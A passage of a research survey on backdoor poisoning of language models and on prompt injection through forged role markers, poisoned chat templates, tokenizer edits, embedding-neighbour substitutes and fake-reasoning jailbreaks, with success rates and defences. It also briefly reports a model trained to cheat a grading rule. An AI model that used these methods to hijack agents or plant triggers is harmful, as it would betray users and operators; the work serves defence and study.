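Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a regression model. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael always occurs together with the number task, so nothing shows which of them goes with German. The training attributes most of the effect to the task, and ordinary questions don't involve that task. The clean lists have the same task without any German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the fraction of the trait that the trigger brings out is:

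$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to change, and $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. With the researchers' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 clean examples that match perfectly ($q = 1$) raises $L$ to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, $q$ is 0 and adding more of it does not change $L$.

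The experiments support that last point. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the model never answered in German. But the effect also occurs with other kinds of data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers that cheat a grading rule, each under a system prompt asking for such cheating, and then tested it on unrelated questions under the same prompt. It gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. When 80% of the training examples were honest answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%.

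This is consistent with the finding that clean data makes little difference to the gibberish trigger. In that attack, the random tokens come straight after the trigger, so the poison is already unambiguous and clean text adds nothing. Dilution helps the attacker when the poisoned examples could be explained in another way. Clarke and colleagues tested small models, almost always by training an adapter, and did not test pretraining.

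### Why the results differ

| Where the poison entered | What the trigger does | Later clean training | ASR before and after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, German trigger (Souly and colleagues) | switches to German | fine-tuning on German questions with English answers | high → about 0% |
| Pretraining, file path (Hu and colleagues) | runs a fixed command | DPO, then reinforcement learning on terminal tasks | 92.0% → 92.7% (any of 32 attempts) |
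| Supervised fine-tuning (Sanderson and colleagues) | complies with harmful requests | preference training on harmlessness | over 90% → about 0% |
| Supplied weights (Zhan and colleagues) | uploads secrets | supervised fine-tuning on coding | 100% → 7–20% |
| The same models | uploads secrets | reinforcement learning on coding | 7–20% → 7–20% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (Chen and colleagues) | obeys text in the data section | SecAlign, phishing task | 100% → about 98% |

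Whether a backdoor survives depends less on the stage at which the poison enters than on what the later training aims to teach. Some backdoors planted in pretraining survived, and others vanished. Training a model to be harmless contradicts a jailbreak trigger, and training it to answer German questions in English contradicts a language-switching backdoor. But training it to use a terminal doesn't contradict a backdoor that makes it run a certain command when it sees a certain path.

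The trigger also matters. Hu and colleagues found that, with the same amount of poison, a trigger that occurs naturally in the user's request worked far better than a rare string in the surrounding text. The form of the clean data matters too. Gradients from clean data can weaken a backdoor, but in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, clean data supplied the contrast that made the trigger work.

The backdoor survived SecAlign, even though SecAlign teaches models to ignore instructions in data, the opposite of the planted behaviour. The number of poisoned examples may explain this. Chen and colleagues used 2,000 in their main experiment, shown in the table. In their follow-up test with 100, clean StruQ training removed the attacker's advantage. Clean preference training also switched off Sanderson and colleagues' backdoors, which came from 180 poisoned examples or fewer. This pattern fits Zhan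 and colleagues' finding that stronger backdoors survive better, but it comes from comparing different models, behaviours and defences. A single experiment that varied the amount of poison under each kind of training would be a much better test.

### What this implies for the hierarchy

Hierarchy training probably removes weak triggers and a general tendency to obey untrusted text, whichever training stage introduced them. Developers can't rely on it to remove a strong trigger, and they can rely even less on the stages that usually follow. Reinforcement learning for coding or mathematics, for example, puts little pressure on the model to change its response to a trigger phrase that never appears during that training.

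The dilution result is a specific worry for datasets like SecAlign's. If an attacker added examples with a trigger, the thousands of clean examples around them would have the same format and tasks but no trigger, which is the contrast that worked best for Clarke and colleagues. Testing the suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could then make the batch look safe when it isn't. Nobody has tried this with hierarchy data.

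The other gap is whether poison can plant a stated rule, such as one about whose instructions an assistant should follow. Such a rule would be more abstract than the link Hu and colleagues' documents made between a trigger and one fixed command. They leave open whether pretraining poison can plant anything more than a memorised string. Their post-training also targeted general helpfulness, terminal skills and safety, not conflicts between sources.

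There is little evidence for leading models. Souly and colleagues' work on GPT-3.5 Turbo covers only fine-tuning. They also cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment in which backdoors fine-tuned into one of Anthropic's Claude models survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models. None of the studies described here planted a backdoor in the pretraining of a model that size. Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers put harmless backdoors into their own large pretraining runs and check which ones remain at the end. At least one open model, Gaperon, has language-switching triggers from its original pretraining, which *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) used to study removal. A more useful trigger to plant would make the model treat text in a tool result as a user's request.

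## Can an attacker get real role markers into untrusted text?

On open models that companies run on their own servers, an attacker can often get a real role marker into untrusted text by typing it. A role marker works much like a backdoor trigger that the developer trained in deliberately, so an attacker who can use one doesn't need to poison the training data. Typing the marker works if the server's tokenizer turns those characters into the reserved token rather than several ordinary tokens. Operators can configure the tokenizer to produce ordinary tokens, but the standard setting for this misses some reserved tokens, and an attacker who searches for substitutes can recover most of the marker's effect.

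### How typed text becomes a reserved token

A chat model's tokenizer first searches the text for strings that belong to reserved tokens and replaces each one with the token's id. It then breaks the rest into ordinary tokens. The search lets the chat template write its markers as plain text. But the template joins Bob's email to the other messages before the tokenizer runs, so the tokenizer searches the email too.

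Willison (2024) passed on a warning about this from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the problem to SQL injection, the database attack that parameterised queries prevent. Hugging Face's software library has had an option since August 2023 that encodes typed markers as ordinary tokens, but Willison noted that many programs failed to make the distinction. Two years later, Zhan and colleagues tried six markers on vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models. All six reached the model as reserved tokens, from user messages and from tool results. (These are the authors of *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, not the team that studied backdoors in coding agents.)

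Some hosted services reject any text that contains role-marker strings, but others don't. Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *MetaBreak*, tested two chat platforms, Poe and HuggingChat, by asking a model to repeat a word with a marker typed in the middle. The replies showed that neither platform removed the marker. Ding (2025), in *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, reported that typed reserved tokens can also crash a server, both in open-source software and on several cloud platforms.

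### Separating the token from its text

ChatInject (2026) had already shown that injections work much better inside an imitation of the model's own chat template, but the improvement could come from the text of the markers or from the reserved tokens. Zhan and colleagues separated the two explanations by keeping the text byte-for-byte identical and changing only its encoding.

They took cases from InjecAgent, in which an agent with a user's task reads a tool result containing an injected instruction. The forged text closes the tool result, opens a system message with the attacker's instruction, and then opens a new user message. An attack succeeds if the model's next reply calls the tool the attacker named. Three versions of each prompt contain the same bytes:

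- In the "reserved" version, the forged markers are reserved tokens.
- In the "split" version, ordinary tokens spell out the same markers.
- In the "matched" version, the markers are reserved tokens, but some ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result are cut into unusually small pieces.

The matched version is needed because splitting the markers also lengthens the prompt, by 7 to 33 tokens, and a different token sequence can change a model's behaviour by itself. The matched prompt has exactly as many tokens as the split one, so the two differ only in whether the markers keep their reserved ids and in where the extra tokens fall. The researchers call the difference in attack success rate (ASR) the identity gap:

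$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{matched}) - \text{ASR}(\text{split})$$

The experiment used 400 cases for each of two attack types and ran them on four models, three to five times each. In "direct harm", the injected instruction tells the model to call a harmful tool, and in "data stealing", it tells the model to send the user's data to the attacker. A fourth version replaced the markers with role labels in plain words.

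| Model | Attack | Plain words | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
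| Seed-OSS-36B | data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

In the direct-harm cases on Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded in about 393 of 400 cases with reserved tokens, but only about 159 with the same text in ordinary tokens. The extra tokens explain almost none of this difference, since the matched version did nearly as well as the reserved one. So in more than half the cases, whether the model chose the user's tool or the attacker's depended on a server setting that a log of the text wouldn't show. When the markers were split into ordinary tokens, the forged template did worse than plain words, so the text of Llama's markers gave the attacker no advantage without the reserved ids.

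The gap was between 39 and 66 points on three of the four models, and it was statistically significant in every run. It also appeared when the researchers moved the extra tokens next to the markers, split the markers into single characters, or ran the model with different software.

### Why Qwen3-8B looks different

Qwen3-8B followed the forged message almost as often when its markers were split as when they were intact. The model seems to have relied on the markers' spelling, because capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points. On the other models, the same edit changed the success rate by less than 10 points.

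Qwen3-8B also writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the researchers switched this off, the split version's success rate on direct harm fell from 75% to 36%, while the versions with reserved tokens did slightly better than before. The gap between them grew from 8 points to 50. Apparently, the model needs to reason to recognize the split text as a system message, whereas a reserved token takes effect without reasoning.

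An operator of Qwen3-8B therefore can't rely on splitting. With another forged conversation, in which a fake assistant message confirmed that the tool call had worked, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time under every encoding. A third forged conversation gave a gap of 19 points between encodings. On Llama-3.1, the same two conversations gave gaps of 55 and 62 points.

An earlier study by Deng and colleagues reported that splitting the markers made no difference on Qwen3-8B, where the probability of the attacker's tool call moved only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced this result by making the model begin a tool call and measuring how it divided its probability among the available tools. On the cases that Deng and colleagues' method selects, the attacker's tool always started above 99%, so the measure could hardly change. When the model could write its own reply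 freely, the same split lowered the attacker's success by 54 points. Llama-3.1 showed a 40-point drop even when it was made to begin a tool call.

InjecAgent only checks the model's next tool call, while AgentDojo requires the agent to carry the attack through to the end. Fewer attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, so the gaps were smaller, at 10 points for Qwen3-8B and 7 for Qwen3-32B. With Llama-3.1 on AgentDojo's banking tasks, splitting the markers reduced the attack success rate from 22.5% to 6.7%, which is worthwhile for a change that requires no training.

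### Authority in a single vector

A model computes with a token's vector, not its id, so in 510 direct-harm cases Zhan and colleagues also left the forged prompt unchanged and replaced only the vector at each marker's position.

On Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with the marker's own vector, 96.1% with the vector of an unrelated reserved token, and 58.4% with the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces. It succeeded 98.4% of the time with the ordinary token vector closest in direction to the marker's. On Qwen3-8B, the attack worked as well with another reserved token's vector as with the marker's own, but less well with the closest ordinary token vector.

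Llama-3.1 therefore responds to a region of vector space rather than to a specific token id, and at least one ordinary token lies in that region. An unrelated reserved token also works. One of those tested normally marks the end of a text, so the models may be responding to something that control tokens have in common rather than to the specific meaning "a new message starts here".

Post-training appears to give the markers this power. The researchers compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using the raw scores (logits) each model gave the attacker's tool and the user's tool. The identity gap is how many points a reserved marker adds to the lead of the attacker's tool over the user's, compared with a split marker. The gap rose in all three pairs, but by very different amounts: from 0.15 to 7.82 on Qwen3-1.7B, from −0.46 to 0.68 on Qwen3-8B, and from −2.60 to 0.33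 on Seed-OSS-36B. Each point multiplies the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's by about 2.7, so a gap of 7.82 multiplies them by around 2,500 and a gap of 0.33 by only 1.4.

This fits how models learn roles. In the post-training data, a reserved marker appears only at a real boundary between messages, so the model can safely treat it as proof that a new message has begun. Training a model harder to obey system messages could therefore make a forged one more effective, as long as reserved tokens can get into untrusted text. Zhan and colleagues suggest running their comparison on StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, but they haven't done so.

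### What re-encoding leaves out

The obvious fix is to encode typed markers as ordinary tokens. The Hugging Face option does this only for tokens that the model's configuration file declares "special". Many models have other reserved tokens that mark tool calls and tool results, and these surround untrusted text in an agent. Developers often declare them as ordinary additions to the vocabulary, in which case the option still encodes typed copies as real markers, without any warning.

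Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers load without custom code. These models share 67 tokenizer configurations. Even with the option switched on, an attacker could insert at least one reserved tool-protocol token (a category that includes the markers around a model's reasoning) in 33 of the configurations, which cover 255 of the models. The problem affects the Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 configurations they examined, but not those of Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss.

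The tokens that slip through are less dangerous than a forged system message. With them, Bob can end the real tool result early and open a second, fake one, but his text still reaches the model as tool output. This attack's success rate was 18 to 51 percentage points lower than that of the forged system message, depending on the model. Even so, using reserved tokens instead of split ones raised the attacker's success rate by 9 to 20 points on all four models tested.

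A more thorough fix is to tokenize trusted and untrusted text separately. For untrusted text, the server uses a copy of the tokenizer that doesn't search for reserved tokens. Unlike StruQ's filter, this deletes no text, and it leaves ordinary content unchanged. The modified tokenizer didn't change any tokens in 545 normal tool outputs from AgentDojo. Agents completed 69.0% of harmless tasks with the fix and 64.9% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

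The operator has to know which parts of the prompt are untrusted and keep them separate until they have been tokenized. If the server joins everything into one string before that, an ordinary tokenizer will turn typed markers into reserved tokens. Careless implementations can also damage the text. For example, calling the tokenizer's inner encoding routine directly passes a quick test on typed markers but drops leading spaces and makes emoji disappear.

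### Attackers who look for a substitute

Complete re-encoding guarantees that untrusted text contains no reserved token, but the text may still contain something the model treats like one. The result with Llama-3.1's nearest ordinary vector suggests that an attacker would look for ordinary tokens whose vectors are close to a reserved token's.

Zhan and colleagues tested this by generating 115 to 133 alternative spellings of the markers for each model. Some were misspelled or used similar-looking letters. Others replaced the marker with an embedding neighbour, an ordinary token whose vector is close to that of the reserved token. They picked the best candidate on one set of cases and measured it on another.

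| Model | Best attack without re-encoding | Re-encoding, best of six fixed respellings | Re-encoding, best spelling found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |

Re-encoding looks like a strong defence on three of the models when tested against six respellings chosen in advance, but it takes away only 2 to 12 points against the search. On the three models where the reserved token mattered most, the most successful candidate was an embedding neighbour. On Llama-3.1, the most successful candidate looked nothing like a role marker, and no variant that kept the marker's general appearance succeeded more than 59% of the time. Jia and colleagues had similarly broken StruQ by framing injections with the ordinary tokens closest to its delimiters.

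A server that also blocked the neighbours would need a fairly long list, because the best one for Llama-3.1 was only the fourteenth-nearest to the real marker. The neighbours are also ordinary vocabulary entries that can appear in legitimate text. Nobody seems to have tested how much an extended list would help. An attacker needs the model's vectors to find neighbours, and these are available to download for open models but not for closed ones.

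The idea of using neighbours comes from *MetaBreak*, which applied it to jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. On four open models with 14 to 72 billion weights, the attack succeeded 62.0% of the time on average. Removing every reserved token from the user's text cut that to 26.4%, about the same as asking the harmful question directly. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the reserved tokens with their closest neighbours, the success rate returned to roughly its original level.

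Closeness mattered a great deal. On the model Phi-4, moving to a slightly more distant substitute, with a similarity score of 77% instead of 83%, reduced success by 34 points. The choice of measure mattered too. Cosine similarity ignores length, and reserved tokens tend to have much shorter vectors than ordinary words, so Zhu and colleagues used the straight-line distance between the two points instead:

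$$d(v_1, v_2) = \lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert_2$$

### Escaping designed for web pages

Some developers rely on an earlier filter without knowing exactly what it covers. Many build their prompts with Handlebars, a program for filling text into templates, originally meant for web pages. By default, it escapes inserted text, rewriting characters such as angle brackets so that a browser can't mistake them for code. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) examines how this escaping affects forged role markers.

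Whether an attacker can insert real role markers depends on the markers' punctuation. Escaping breaks every marker made with angle brackets, including those of Qwen and Llama 3. In Llama 2's format, which also uses square brackets, a third of the markers survive. Escaping doesn't change Markdown headings or labels that consist of a name and a colon. These results depend only on the escaping rules, so they are the same for any model.

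Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four commercial models, with seven styles of marker. On GPT-4o mini, escaping cut the success rate of injections with Llama 3 markers from 56% to 12%, but injections with colon labels always succeeded, with or without escaping. Across all seven styles, it cut the model's rate from 68% to 54%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini followed more than 90% of the injections with or without escaping, and followed most of those that had no marker. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none, although the attacks were fixed templates not adapted to the model.

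All the forged markers in this study reached the models as ordinary text, so it tested imitations rather than real reserved tokens. Rashidi expects escaping to make more difference on a server that converts typed markers into reserved tokens. This seems likely, because a broken string can no longer match a reserved token. But the operator of such a server could fix the tokenizer instead, which would not depend on web pages and chat templates sharing punctuation. Neither measure stops imitation markers, and *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that these still fool leading models.

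### When the template itself is hostile

So far, the attacker has had to get markers past the server's software. An attacker at level 4 supplies some of that software, so he can make the real chat template insert his instruction into the prompt after a genuine role marker.

People who run open models often download them as GGUF files, each of which contains the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template. The original developer usually publishes the full-size weights, and volunteers make the compressed GGUF versions. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million such files. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) changed only the chat template in files like these.

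The template is a small program, so it can contain conditions. Let $m$ be the conversation, $T(m)$ the prompt that the clean template produces, $\tau$ a trigger phrase and $\pi$ the attacker's instruction. The altered template $T'$ does the following:

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi \text{ as a system message, followed by } T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains } \tau \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

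This takes fewer than ten extra lines. Because ordinary code checks for the trigger, rather than a poisoned model's weights, the trigger always works and later training can't weaken it. The triggers were phrases that users might well type, such as "please answer precisely", so the attacker doesn't need to be present. In one demonstration, the text of a web shop's payment form set off the backdoor. A template could check the text of an email in the same way, so Bob could set off the backdoor whenever he liked.

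Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights, using the clean and the altered template, each with and without the trigger. One hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on 500 factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present with the altered template, and barely changed in the other conditions. Another instruction was to include the attacker's web address, which the models did 90% of the time in plain view and 81% of the time in a hidden comment. Results were similar across four programs for running the models.

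They also ran 3,868 episodes with agents. On AgentDojo, the attacker's task succeeded in 61% of triggered episodes with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, it succeeded in under 1%. AgentDojo's delimiter defence, which marks off the untrusted text, made no difference because the attacker's instruction wasn't in that text. On a second benchmark, a warning in the prompt lowered Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent failed all its ordinary tasks.

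The privilege hierarchy offers no protection here, because it requires the model to obey a system message behind a real marker. Models that are better at following instructions may be more exposed. Accuracy under attack was 19% for the smallest Llama model and 0.2% for the largest, though Fogel and colleagues don't claim to have shown a causal link. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

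### Checking the files

Unlike with a backdoor in the weights, a person can open the template and read the condition, the trigger and the hidden instruction, but hardly anyone does. Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned files to Hugging Face, and its security scans, which look for malware and unsafe code, raised no warning. When told of the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its platform, and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, replied that users are responsible for what they download.

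The simplest check is to extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it with the one the original developer published, which reveals any added lines. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level The Threat of Poisoned Templates* points out that an attacker can make the repository's web page display a clean template while the file contains a poisoned one, so the check has to use the downloaded file. Many people change templates for good reasons, so a platform that flagged every difference would raise a lot of false alarms. The comparison is much more practical for a single company, which can also skip it by running the model with the developer's own template instead of the bundled one.

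Platforms could instead scan for the combination that makes up the backdoor, a test for a particular phrase in a user's message followed by an added system instruction. Fogel and colleagues say that such a scan would have caught their files but that an attacker who expects it could disguise the code. Human review may also be practical, because the 1.8 million files contain only 3,130 distinct templates. Reviewers could read each template once and then look only at new ones.

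How often this happens is unclear. The web page *Canary* reports 24 malicious templates among about 185,000 models on Hugging Face, but that figure deserves little weight because the page has no named author or date.

The tokenizer's files need the same check. Anyone who repackages a model can edit tokenizer.json, the file that pairs each string with its id (Divyanshu, 2026). An attacker could edit it so that an innocent-looking string in Bob's email turns into the reserved token that opens a system message. Neither a comparison of the template alone nor a filter for the usual markers would catch this.

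## Why do imitation markers work even when the real ones are blocked?

Imitation markers work because models use more than the real markers to work out who wrote a piece of text. They also use its style and the text around it, and an attacker controls both. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls this failure role confusion, in which untrusted text that imitates a role gains that role's authority. In one test on six commercial models, requests that imitated the user from inside a tool result succeeded at least 63% as often as requests from the real user.

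### Forged users and real ones

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measures how much an attacker gains by copying a chat template. Wrapping ordinary injections in the target model's role markers raised the average attack success rate across six open models from 5.2% to 32.1% on AgentDojo and from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent. Adding a fake conversation in which the assistant gradually agrees to the attacker's request raised the InjecAgent figure to 52.3%.

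The attack also worked on closed models, whose templates are secret. With markers copied from Qwen3, its success rate on InjecAgent rose from 9.6% to 31.7% on GPT-4o, from 2.3% to 29.8% on Grok-3 and from 1.4% to 27.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 4's template, however, made the attack on GPT-4o less successful than it was with plain text. Among open models, the attack worked better the more closely the borrowed template resembled the target's own.

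Edelman and colleagues ran a stricter test in October 2026. In their attack, which they call role spoofing, forged text shows the assistant finishing the user's task and the user then asking for something else. The markers are always imitations, because typed markers reach the model as ordinary tokens. In the control condition, the real user makes the same request after the first task is done. Without this control, a model that refuses a harmful task no matter who asks would seem to have resisted the injection.

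They drew more than a hundred random pairs of tasks per model from AgentDojo's office workspace:

| Model | Injection's success relative to the real user's | Obeyed the injection | Obeyed the real user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
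| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

For four of the six models, impersonating the user worked nearly as well as sending a real user message. Claude Opus 5 probably doesn't give injections more weight than user messages, since a ratio of 100% is within the margin of error.

These figures come from a permissive threat model in which the attacker's text entered the tool result unescaped, with line breaks and quotation marks intact. AgentDojo normally uses YAML, a format that escapes them. Under YAML the attack still reached 86.6% of the control rate on GPT-5.4, but the researchers did not get it to work on Claude Opus 5. When they escaped the attacker's text in JSON, another common format, the attack reached 82.6% on GPT-5.4 and 83.6% on Claude Opus 5. The format can therefore matter a lot for a particular model, but escaping alone is not a dependable defence.

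In a simpler testbed, an assistant reads one tool result and then makes one further call. The attacker's task comes from the same pool as the user's, so most injected requests look like things a user might want. About a third are security-sensitive, such as redirecting future payouts. The attack succeeded every time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and in over 98% of cases on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rate was lower on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%, but that model's resistance did not carry over to the AgentDojo tasks.

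Edelman and colleagues did not test the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

### A correct rule that needs only two layers

A language model should easily be able to tell who is speaking. The template starts every message with a reserved token, followed by the name of the role. The model only has to find the latest reserved start token before the text in question, read the role name after it, and ignore any imitation start marker made of ordinary tokens.

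Edelman and colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can follow this rule. In the first layer, each position looks at the token just before it. A role word such as "user" thereby records whether it follows a real start marker ($s^{\text{real}} \approx 1$) or an imitation ($s^{\text{fake}} \approx 1$). The second layer gives every position $j$ a score:

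$$S_j = \kappa j + \beta\,(n_j + s_j^{\text{real}} + \eta\, s_j^{\text{fake}})$$

Here $n_j$ is 1 if the token is "user" or "tool" and 0 otherwise. The model attends to the position with the highest score and takes the role from the word there. The term $\kappa j$ favours later positions, but $\beta$ is so large that being later can't make up for a missing marker. The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much an imitation marker counts.

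Suppose Bob's email contains an imitation marker followed by the word "user". The real "tool" label before the email scores about $2\beta$. If $\eta = 0$, Bob's "user" scores only about $\beta$, and the model correctly treats his text as tool output. If $\eta = 1$, both words score about $2\beta$, and the model treats Bob's instruction as a user's request because his "user" comes later.

The right value of $\eta$ is hard to learn. In a conversation without imitation markers, $s^{\text{fake}}$ is zero everywhere, so $\eta$ drops out of the formula. The safe and unsafe models then give the same outputs and have the same loss, so training does not favor either. Clean training can leave a backdoor in place for the same reason.

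Training might not favour markers at all, because content predicts the role almost as well. A short request usually comes from a user, and a block of structured data usually comes from a tool. The same two-layer network can follow this rule too, by averaging how typical the nearby words are of each role. All three rules work on ordinary conversations and differ only under attack:

| How the model infers the role | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Fake markers | Both together |
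|---|---|---|---|---|
| From content | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| From any marker, real or fake | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| From real markers only | right | right | right | right |

The proof shows that a correct solution exists, not that a real model contains any of these three circuits. Large models probably combine several cues.

### What models learn instead

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, had already found signs that hierarchy training can teach something other than roles. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on that of Wallace and colleagues. They then gave the model a system message telling it to refuse certain requests, and added an order to ignore that constraint in either the user's message or the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the order was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was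 in the system message, compared with 100% and 74% for the original model. Training had therefore made the model less sensitive to where the order came from. The test was small, and a system message that contradicts itself has no obviously correct reading, but a benchmark that puts attacks only in the user's message could not have shown this change.

To find out what a model uses instead, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the system message sets a task and the user message is only data. When they swapped the contents of the two messages, the model's answers stayed mostly the same. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appear. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance to one set of attacks from 33% to 96%.

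The retrained model had a different weakness. It resisted a simple test attack every time when the system message began with the key instruction, but less than half the time when a few harmless sentences came before that instruction. Wang and colleagues then caused the same failure by changing only the position numbers the network receives. So the model was treating text near the start of the input as authoritative, whether or not it contained the key instruction. Ye and colleagues later found that the further text is from the start, the less it resembles a system message inside the network, and that inserting extra system markers made no difference.

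New training data reduced the model's reliance on both shortcuts, but Wang and colleagues expect that others would take their place. They suspect that delimiters are a weak signal because pretraining contains so little text in that format. Also training the delimiters' own vectors barely helped. For the two attacks that defeated the first model most often, resistance rose from 33% to 35% against one and fell from 33% to 32% against the other.

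### Sounding like the user

Ye and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to look for role confusion. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles and trained the probes to tell which markers surrounded each token. Because the passages were identical, the probes could only learn how the markers change the activations.

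They applied the probes to a conversation about gardening on gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probes assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with no markers and 85% with the entire conversation inside a single user message. In four open models, text written like a user's message but placed inside tool markers scored 76% to 88% for "user" and never above 20% for "tool".

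An attacker can exploit this by writing fake reasoning in the model's own style. On 313 harmful requests, standard jailbreaks succeeded against six OpenAI models at most 4% of the time. Adding fake reasoning to the request raised the average success rate to 60%. The rate was above 80% for the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 family. Absurd arguments, such as permission that depends on the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones. Rewriting the fake reasoning in another style while keeping its argument cut success from 61% to 10%, so the style mattered far more than the argument.

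To test ordinary prompt injection, Ye and colleagues put one fixed command to upload a secret file inside 212 wrappers, some of which simply stated that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command looked least like user text to the probe and 70% when it looked most like it.

This is strong evidence that role confusion predicts attack success, but a persuasive wrapper could raise both without one causing the other. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested the causal link by editing a model's activations. They located the direction in activation space that separates a sentence given as an instruction from the same sentence given as data. On one set of attacks, pushing Qwen2.5-7B's activations away from "instruction" in a late layer reduced the attacks' success rate from 46% to 26%. Role confusion therefore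 seems to be a cause of these failures, though probably not the only one. Edits in earlier layers had little effect on which tool the model chose, even where a probe could already read the role, so the model doesn't necessarily act on the role signal at every layer where a probe can read it.

### Who said what?

Ye and colleagues argue that style dominates, but Edelman and colleagues found that the balance between style and markers depends on the model. They gave models a conversation, asked whether the message containing a certain short phrase was a tool result, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This tests whether the model can identify the speaker without also testing whether it would refuse a harmful task.

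In one version, the researchers mislead the model with content alone. They pack several real messages into one without adding fake markers, so a user's words might appear inside a tool result. In the other, they use only structure, filling every message with random web text, which gives no hint of the speaker, and surrounding part of a message with fake markers. They tried several styles of marker and, for each model, kept the one that worked best.

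Fake markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4, by contrast, made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake markers alone. Few models seemed to use the correct rule. The exact figures depend on the question's wording, so they are a poor basis for ranking models. Still, the results suggest that role spoofing works so widely because it fakes both cues at once.

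### Fixing one cue can strengthen the other

Training a model against prompt injection may replace one bad rule with another. Edelman and colleagues showed this with a two-layer toy model trained on invented conversations. The words in user and tool messages come from different distributions, and so do the words in the replies to each. A reply therefore shows whether the model treated a message as user or tool text.

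The training has three stages that imitate those of a real model:

- In pretraining, 90% of the conversations have no markers at all, and the rest have markers made of ordinary tokens.
- In instruction tuning, every message has real reserved markers and content that fits its role.
- In adversarial training, half of the conversations contain a message whose words come from the wrong role's distribution, and the correct reply follows the real marker.

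After instruction tuning, the model replied correctly to ordinary conversations and ignored fake markers, but misleading content fooled it. Adversarial training fixed that but made the model vulnerable to fake markers. Attacks that combined the two succeeded at both stages. The model's attention shifted correspondingly, from mostly nearby content to the most recent role word that followed any marker, real or fake.

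The adversarial examples contained no fake markers, so training on them did not push $\eta$ to zero. The result also depends on pretraining, where the ordinary-token markers did separate messages. Those markers are a reasonable stand-in for the chat logs in web text, but the researchers chose the 10% share.

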